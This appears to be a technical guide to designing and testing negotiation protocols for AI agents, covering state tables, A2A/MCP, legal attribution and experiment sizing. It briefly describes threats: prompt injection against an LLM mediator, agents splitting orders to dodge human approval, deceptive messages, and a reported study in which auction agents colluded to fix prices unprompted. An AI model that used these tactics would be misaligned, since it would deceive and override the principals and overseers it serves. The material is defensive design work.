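A mediator removes the need for agents to persuade each other, but agents that report their own values can still gain by lying. Suppose the mediator sets the price midway between the two reports, and a seller whose true cost is 40 claims it is 80. A buyer that honestly reports a value of 100 then pays 90, which is 20 more than if both had been honest. When the mediator is a language model, agents may also try prompt injection on it. Sending it only numbers in fixed fields would remove most of that risk.

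How well *human approval* works depends on what triggers it. If a manager has to approve orders above 1,000, a supplier's agent can split an order of 5,000 into six parts of about 833. The platform should therefore add up what a principal has agreed with each supplier over, say, a month. It can also require approval for deals of any size when the price is close to the principal's limit, which would catch the price of 99. But a manager who sees only that 99 is below 100 may approve it without knowing that 70 was possible, so the request should include a comparison, such as recent prices for similar goods.

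### Should a better agent get a better price?

One objection to going beyond the reservation-price check is that unequal gains can be a legitimate reward for a better agent. Firms pay for skilled negotiators, and few people think a firm should return what its negotiator won. If a platform evened out every deal, nobody would have a reason to build or buy a better agent, and the extra surplus that capable agents find might disappear. The weaker side can also benefit from facing a better agent. A buyer who values an item at 100 gains 19.6 on average from a seller's agent that closes 98% of sales at a price of 80, but only 18 from one that closes 60% at 70. In the Yale team's experiment, o3 took the largest share of the surplus and also had the highest deal rate in both roles.

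This argument doesn't justify deals that should never happen. Suppose a good costs the seller 60 and is worth 50 to the buyer, but the buyer has a strong agent that gets it for 45. The buyer gains 5 and the seller loses 15, so the sale destroys 10 in value. Blocking it doesn't reduce the reward for creating value. Prompt injection is also hard to defend as bargaining skill, because it works by making an agent disobey its own principal.

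For prices within the range both sides would accept, the strongest reply is that principals may not notice their disadvantage. People who haggle for themselves can see when the other side is better at it, but people who delegate may see only a completed deal within their limit. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, weak buyers facing a strong seller paid only 1–2% more than a strong buyer did, while weak sellers facing a strong buyer received 7–14% less. These are percentages of the whole price, so the proportional loss of profit is larger. For example, if a seller would have gained 30 at a price of 70, a 14% lower price reduces that gain by 9.8, or about a third.

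An overpayment of 2% is very hard to detect from one principal's own records. If prices for similar purchases typically vary by 10%, a buyer would need about 400 purchases with each of two agents to reliably detect a 2% difference between them. A household might never make that many. In Anthropic's Project Deal, the stronger model's advantage was only two or three dollars per item. Small losses still add up across a market, and MIT Sloan (2026) notes that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents for supplier deals at scale.

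A platform has enough data to tell each principal every month how its prices compare with what others paid for the same goods, and it could do so without naming anyone or changing any deal. A principal that learns it pays 5% more than others can switch agents or accept the difference. Better agents would still be rewarded, but they could no longer rely on customers not knowing what others pay.

This helps only principals who can get a better agent. For the others, a platform could provide planning software that works with the model they already have. In *PieArena*, such software improved weaker models' results considerably but leading models' results only modestly, so offering it to everyone should narrow the gap.

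## Writing the protocol as software and testing it

A rule protects an agent only if software applies it every time, even in unusual cases. The rule "agents take turns" doesn't specify what happens if an agent stays silent, sends an offer twice, or accepts an offer that expired a second ago. A designer can find these gaps by writing the protocol as a table of states, with a next step for every possible move.

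### A complete protocol in one table

The protocol below handles the running example, a sale in which the agents negotiate price and delivery date. A random draw picks who makes the first offer. The agents alternate for up to five offers, and a coin toss then decides who makes a sixth and final one. Each move has a 60-second limit.

| State | Who may act | Permitted messages and next state | After 60 seconds |
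|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | The opener | Offer → Offer open; End → No deal | No deal |
| Offer open (first to fourth) | The recipient | Accept → Deal; Counteroffer → next offer open; End → No deal | No deal |
| Fifth offer open | The recipient | Accept → Deal; Decline → Final turn; End → No deal | No deal |
| Final turn | The agent that wins the toss | Offer → Final offer open; End → No deal | No deal |
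| Final offer open | The recipient | Accept → Deal; End → No deal | No deal |
| Deal | Nobody | None | – |
| No deal | Nobody | None | – |

Every path through the protocol ends within eight minutes. Only an explicit acceptance creates a deal, so an agent that crashes and goes silent can't buy anything by accident. Some of Lorenzoni and colleagues' test conversations stopped after the last offer, without an acceptance. In a real market, the two sides could then disagree about whether they had a deal.

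Each offer needs a record that software can read without interpreting prose. Here is the seller's offer of early delivery at 85.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Negotiation | N-482 |
| Offer number | 3 |
| Message identifier | m-7f21 |
| Sender | Seller's agent |
| Item and quantity | K-9, 1 unit |
| Total price | 85.00 |
| Delivery date | March 12 |
| Expires | 14:05:00 UTC |
| Contract text | Standard sale terms, version 4 |
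| Message (not binding) | "This price includes early delivery." |

The contract-text field follows an idea from *A Practical System Architecture for Contract Automation* (Palm, Bodin and Schelén, 2024). Lawyers write a legal text once, with named blanks, and the agents negotiate only the values for those blanks, which each offer supplies.

### Late, repeated and conflicting messages

If the buyer's acceptance arrives at 14:05:02, after the deadline, the platform replies that the offer has expired and records no deal. It uses its own clock because an agent could backdate a message. If both sides still want the deal, they can start a new negotiation.

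Duplicate messages are routine. Lorenzoni and colleagues' exchange resends any message whose receipt isn't confirmed, and Ghumare advises developers who use Agent2Agent (A2A) to assume that some notifications will arrive twice (*A2A v1.0*, 2026). Suppose a buyer accepts an offer, the confirmation gets lost, and the buyer's software sends the acceptance again. The platform recognises the message identifier and returns its first answer without creating a second order. If the identifier matches but the contents differ, the platform rejects the message.

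Two acceptances can't cross under the protocol above, because only one offer is open at a time and only its recipient can accept it. They can cross if both agents have open offers. Suppose the seller asks 72, the buyer bids 68, and each accepts the other's price at almost the same moment. If the first acceptance counts, the agent that gave way sooner gets the worse price. A better rule sets the price at the midpoint, 70, since each agent has just accepted a price less favourable to it than that.

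Whatever the tie rule, Palm and colleagues hold that a negotiation must never produce more than one accepted offer. The platform must therefore check that an offer is open and record the deal in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two of its servers could each see an open offer and record a sale. Agents that deal without a platform have no shared record. Digital signatures prove what each agent sent, but not which of two crossing messages came first.

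An offer's message can contradict its terms. For example, a seller's agent might enter a price of 85 in the offer's fields but mention 80 in the message. The fields prevail, as in Softmax's *Negotiation games*, where agents can attach a short message to an offer but only the structured offer binds them. This rule alone doesn't stop a buyer's agent from reading the message and mistaking the price for 80. The platform can require every acceptance to repeat the price and delivery date, and reject any that don't match the offer. It can also return an offer to its sender when a number in the message differs from the fields.

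### What A2A and MCP supply

Two standards carry much of the traffic between agents. A2A lets one agent delegate work to another, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. A2A's developers froze version 1.0 in March 2026, and the current version of MCP is dated July 28, 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now hosts both.

| Need | A2A 1.0 | MCP, July 2026 | Left to the designer |
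|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A public card for each agent, which can carry a signature | Rules for logging in to a server | Whether an agent may commit its principal |
| Message format | Text, files or structured data | A formal description of each tool's inputs | The fields of an offer |
| Progress | A task with an identifier and a state | Identifiers that agents pass from call to call | Whose turn it is and how many offers remain |
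| Ending | Completed, failed, canceled or rejected | An optional extension for long tasks | Whether there is a deal, and on what terms |

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* uses terms that can be misleading here. It lists negotiation among its goals, but negotiation there means agreeing on whether to exchange text, files or structured data. A task can also be "completed" even if the talks ended without a deal, and "rejected" refers to a task rather than a price.

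A2A enforces a few helpful rules. For example, it returns an error if an agent sends a message to a finished task, which stops some late acceptances. But it doesn't define when an offer expires within a task that is still running. By default, an A2A call waits until the task finishes or needs input, so a negotiation that pauses for a manager's approval can time out unless the developer changes the default.

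MCP's new version removed the sessions that used to tie an agent to one server, according to Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026). Any server can now handle any request, and a tool that needs to remember something between calls gives the agent an identifier to send back. Every call to a negotiation tool would have to include the negotiation number and the offer number, and the tool would have to keep the state in a database that all its servers share.

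A designer can publish negotiation rules as an A2A *extension*. Agents can list the extensions they support, as documented in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*. If two agents list the same version of the same extension, then before they start, both have the same rules for how many offers they can make and who makes the last one.

### When an automated offer binds its principal

Neither standard determines whether a deal is legally binding. The United Nations' trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 as a template for national laws. Under it, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed what the software did. If the parties have agreed on how to attribute an agent's actions, that agreement governs. Otherwise, the actions are attributed to whoever uses the system to carry them out. A seller whose agent offers 70 is therefore generally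 bound by the offer, even if the seller never saw it.

Under the model law, a party also can't rely on an automated action if it knew or should have known that the other side could not reasonably have expected that action. For example, if a supplier's agent offers 80 units for a total of 45 when the usual price is 45 each, the buyer might not be able to hold the supplier to the offer. The model law has force only where a country enacts it, so a platform should have its users agree in advance on which messages bind them and how much their agents may spend.

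### A framework built on the standards

Albayaydh and Zhao have gone furthest in adding bargaining rules to A2A. They specify two protocols, one for alternating offers and one for a sealed-bid auction. Each offer must carry a turn number and a deadline that can't change, and each acceptance must name the offer it accepts. In the auction, a bidder first sends a coded fingerprint of its bid and reveals the bid later, so it can't change the amount in between. Software between the agents sends back messages that break a firm rule, flags suspicious ones, and logs everything.

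Some of these rules need more work. One requires the two agents' latest claims to total no more than 100% of each good. If one agent claims 80% of a good and the other counters with 50%, the total is 130%, so the rule, read literally, would block most haggling. The software also flags an offer that is worse for its sender than the sender's previous one, although that is just a concession.

The tests cover much less than the specification. Each of two small Llama models bargained with a copy of itself, 30 times per condition, over 100 units each of two goods. The two agents preferred different goods, and each valued its preferred good twice as highly as the other. Giving each agent all of its preferred good yields the highest total value, and splitting both goods evenly yields 75% of it. The table gives the average percentage of the highest total value that completed deals achieved, with the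 standard deviation in brackets.

| Model | Free conversation | Structured offers | Structured offers with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3% (10.2) | 75.8% (15.2) | 78.2% (8.3) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1% (9.3) | 83.5% (6.6) | 82.8% (5.8) |

The smaller model barely beat an even split under any condition. Structured offers seem to have helped Scout find better trades, but the checks did not raise its average. Albayaydh and Zhao stress that checking made the results more uniform. The evidence for this is convincing for the smaller model, but the drop in Scout's variation from 6.6 to 5.8 could easily be chance.

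They had planned to test at least three models and to pair different models with each other, but did neither. A task for three agents succeeded once in 24 attempts. They didn't measure how much time the checks add, and the software can't detect a misleading message if its format is valid. The framework is a useful starting point for a designer, but there is very little evidence so far that it improves deals.

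### Testing one rule at a time

A test of a rule is informative only if nothing else changes along with the rule. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) shows how easily a second change can be introduced by accident. In the paper's games, one agent proposed a plan for three groups, and the plan took effect only if all three representatives voted for it. Two of the four available plans would have left every group better off.

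In the first experiment, Ali gave one copy of the proposer the number of groups that would gain from each plan and a reminder that it needed three votes. A second copy got neither. With both, agreements that helped everyone rose from 1 to 37 in 60 games, but either the counts or the reminder could have caused the increase. Ali then ran 60 new games in which both copies got the reminder and only one got the counts. The counts still raised such agreements from 6 to 31, so the reminder alone doesn't explain the increase.

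The comparison was fair because both copies faced the same payoffs and used the same random seed. But 31 of 60 is close to what chance would produce, since a proposer that picked plans at random would have put a mutually beneficial one to the vote half the time.

A test of a negotiation rule can follow the same approach:

1. Choose the main measure and the number of negotiations before seeing any results.
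2. Fix the model versions, prompts, settings and a list of sales, including some with no possible deal, and run every sale under both rules.
3. Change one rule.
4. Let each model buy in half of its negotiations and sell in the other half.
5. Vary who opens separately from who makes the last offer.
6. Pair each model with its own copy, with other models and with simple scripts.
7. Add agents that try to break the rules.

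Zhang and colleagues built their 1,800 negotiations in much this way. They ran each of 18 combinations of market conditions and opponent behaviour 25 times for every combination of role and opener. They also included simple scripts as a useful baseline. A script that conceded 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer won 39% of the surplus, twice as much as GPT-4o-mini.

The fifth step uses both an even and an odd limit on offers, because when the agents alternate, the limit determines who makes the last offer. The table shows the prices predicted earlier for limits of four and five offers side by side, with both discount factors at 0.9.

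| Offers allowed | Opens | Makes the last offer | Predicted price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Seller | Buyer | 50.9 |
| 4 | Buyer | Seller | 89.1 |
| 5 | Seller | Seller | 90.2 |
| 5 | Buyer | Buyer | 49.8 |

The price averages 70.6 when the seller opens and 69.5 when the buyer does, a difference of about 1. It averages 89.7 when the seller makes the last offer and 50.4 when the buyer does, a difference of about 39. Each average includes one negotiation of each length, so the extra offer in the longer one doesn't distort the comparison. The numbers will differ with real agents, but comparing the same four cells will show which position matters.

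The rule-breaking agents should try everything the state table forbids. They can accept an expired offer, move out of turn, reuse an identifier with a new price, or claim in a message that the other side has already agreed. In each case the platform should return an error and leave the state unchanged. Ordinary models will also break some rules. An agent in one of Albayaydh and Zhao's conversations added the word "ACCEPT" to its own counteroffer. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models, and seven never committed a serious violation, such as an invalid action or a price beyond their own limit, but Qwen3.6-Plus did so in 2.1% of negotiations. On a platform with 10,000 negotiations a day, that would be about 200 cases daily.

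### How many negotiations to run

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a new rule changes the buyer's share of the surplus by 5 percentage points, which is a price change of 3 in the running sale. From one negotiation to the next, the share varies with a standard deviation of 20 points. The usual standard allows a 5% risk of a false alarm when the rule has no effect, and requires an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point change. The number needed under each rule is

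n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20/5)² ≈ 251

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The test needs about 502 negotiations, or 251 under each rule. Halving the change to be detected quadruples the number, to about 1,000 under each rule.

Running the same sales under both rules can reduce the number of runs needed, because a sale that favours buyers under one rule will often favour them under the other. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.5, about 126 pairs are enough.

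Repeating a few sales many times provides less information than running the same number of negotiations on different sales. Suppose a tester runs 25 sales ten times each under the old rule and 25 different sales ten times each under the new one. If the outcomes of repeats of the same sale have a correlation of 0.3, the 250 negotiations under each rule provide about as much information as 68 independent ones.

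Testing many rules also produces false alarms. With ten rules that have no effect, the chance that at least one appears to work is about 40%. A tester who finds one promising rule among ten should test it again on new sales before adopting it.

### When principals can switch agents

These tests hold the agents fixed, but principals may choose different agents once the rules change. Researchers can account for this with *empirical game-theoretic analysis*. They have every available agent negotiate with every other, enter the average gains in a payoff table, and look for equilibria in the principals' choice of agents. Repeating the process under a second rule shows whether the equilibria change.

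Suppose principals can choose a flexible agent or a tough one. Two flexible agents settle in the second round. A tough agent gets a better price from a flexible one, but only in the sixth round. Two tough agents hold out until the tenth and last round, and a fifth of the time they fail to reach a deal. Delay doesn't reduce the value of a deal. The table compares this known ten-round limit with a rule that adds a 10% chance of ending the talks after each refusal, assuming the agents bargain as before.

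| Agents | Gains with a known limit | Gains with random termination |
|---|---|---|
| Both flexible | 30 and 30 | 27 and 27 |
| Tough and flexible | 42 and 18 | 24.8 and 10.6 |
| Both tough | 24 and 24 | 9.3 and 9.3 |

With the known limit, a principal does better with a tough agent whatever the other side uses, so both choose tough agents and gain 24. With random termination, a principal always does better with a flexible agent, so both choose flexible agents and gain 27. Random termination helps only because it changes which agents principals choose. Every pair of agents in the table does worse under it, so a tester who kept the agents fixed would reject it.

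Small errors could change the result. Against a tough opponent under random termination, the flexible agent leads by only 1.3, and a few unlucky negotiations could reverse that lead. Researchers therefore resample their data many times and check how often the same equilibrium appears.

Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (2025), applied this method to agents that divided items they valued differently. They compared nine language-model agents with simple scripts and with agents trained by trial and error, measuring total gains, fairness and *regret*, the amount a principal could gain by switching agents. In the example above, a principal whose flexible agent faces a tough one under the known limit has a regret of 6.

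OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o offered the best balance of total gains and fairness, and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid script called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Prompts with more strategic advice reduced obvious mistakes. These models are long out of date, and the analysis compared agents rather than protocols. It is still a good reason to include a stubborn script in testing, because models that do well against each other may have a weakness that only such an opponent reveals.

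*CoopEval* also includes payoff tables in which each player picks the model that plays for it. The method's main drawback is the number of negotiations it requires. With 11 agents there are 66 possible pairs, including each agent paired with its own copy, so running 251 negotiations per pair takes more than 16,000 negotiations for each rule. The table also covers only the agents tested, and a new model can upset the equilibrium.

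### Signs of failure after launch

A platform should keep every request, offer and reply, along with the model version behind each agent, because a list of completed deals isn't enough to notice problems. In one of Ali's games, a representative asked for a plan that would have helped all three groups. It later vetoed a different plan, which left everyone with the fallback. The vote alone would make that representative look like the obstacle.

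| Sign | Possible cause | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| More talks fail | A model update, or tougher instructions | Rerun the original test sales with the new versions |
| More deals close on the final offer | Agents have learned to wait | Compare prices by who made the last offer |
| One side's share drifts upwards | A protocol position or a weak model | Split the results by role, opener and model |
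| Late or duplicate messages increase | A software fault or an attack | Trace the identifiers and response times |
| Text often contradicts the fields | Confused agents or deliberate deception | See which side gains when it happens |
| Rival sellers' prices converge | Collusion through messages | Read the messages and test the market without them |

The last sign is a realistic worry. *Emergent Price-Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* describes auctions in which every model tested used the message channel to agree on minimum prices, and some agents took turns at the profitable trades, though no prompt had suggested either. Each trade could look normal on its own, so checking deals one at a time would miss the pattern.

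An alarm on the success rate should allow for chance. If 95% of talks normally succeed and the platform handles 1,000 a week, the weekly rate will usually stay within about 1.4 points of 95%. A fall to 93% is worth investigating, but a fall to 94.5% is probably just chance.

Markets also change for reasons unrelated to the protocol, such as a shortage that raises every price. After introducing a new rule, a platform can keep a random 5% of negotiations on the old one. If the buyers' share falls under both rules, the new rule is not the cause. If it falls only under the new rule, the platform can switch back.
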